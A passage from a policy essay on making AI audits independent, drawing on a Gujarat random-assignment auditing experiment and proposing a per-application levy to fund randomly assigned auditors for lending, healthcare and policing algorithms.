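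The experiment simultaneously changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Much of the effect may have come from the repeat measurements, which gave auditors a reason to fear exposure. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment for its audits.

Companies still choose and pay most AI auditors, much as they did under Gujarat's old system. New York City's hiring law bars auditors who helped build the tool or have a financial stake in the company, but lets the company choose and pay them. In the EU, the makers of medical devices choose and pay the outside body that assesses their products. Raji and colleagues cite the hiring software company HireVue, which hired a consulting firm to audit its tool and controlled the publication of the results.

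There are exceptions. NIST tests face recognition software at public expense, so developers cannot withhold a fee to get a better result. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But it can test unreleased models only if the companies give it access.

A regulator could use the Gujarat scheme to audit lenders' track records. Suppose 200 lenders need audits costing $50,000 each, and together they score 20 million applications a year. A levy of 50 cents per application would raise the $10 million needed, and rechecking a fifth of the audits would add 10 cents. A credit union with 1,000 applications would pay $600 instead of $50,000. The levy would spare small deployers much of the cost that critics expect a reporting rule to impose on them.

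Loan audits suit this system because a second auditor can compare the same repayments with credit bureau records and should get nearly the same answer. Sepsis audits would be harder, since doctors can disagree about whether a patient had sepsis, and an honest auditor might lose pay over a difficult case. The regulator could limit the accuracy payments to simpler checks, such as whether the hospital included every patient. Senator Dodd's concern about competence also applies, so the regulator should assign auditors at random from a list of those who have shown they can do the work.

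In policing, the city government that would assign the auditor may also run the police force, so a state auditor would be a better choice. For example, the State Comptroller's auditors found far more possible violations of New York's hiring law than the city department responsible for enforcing it.
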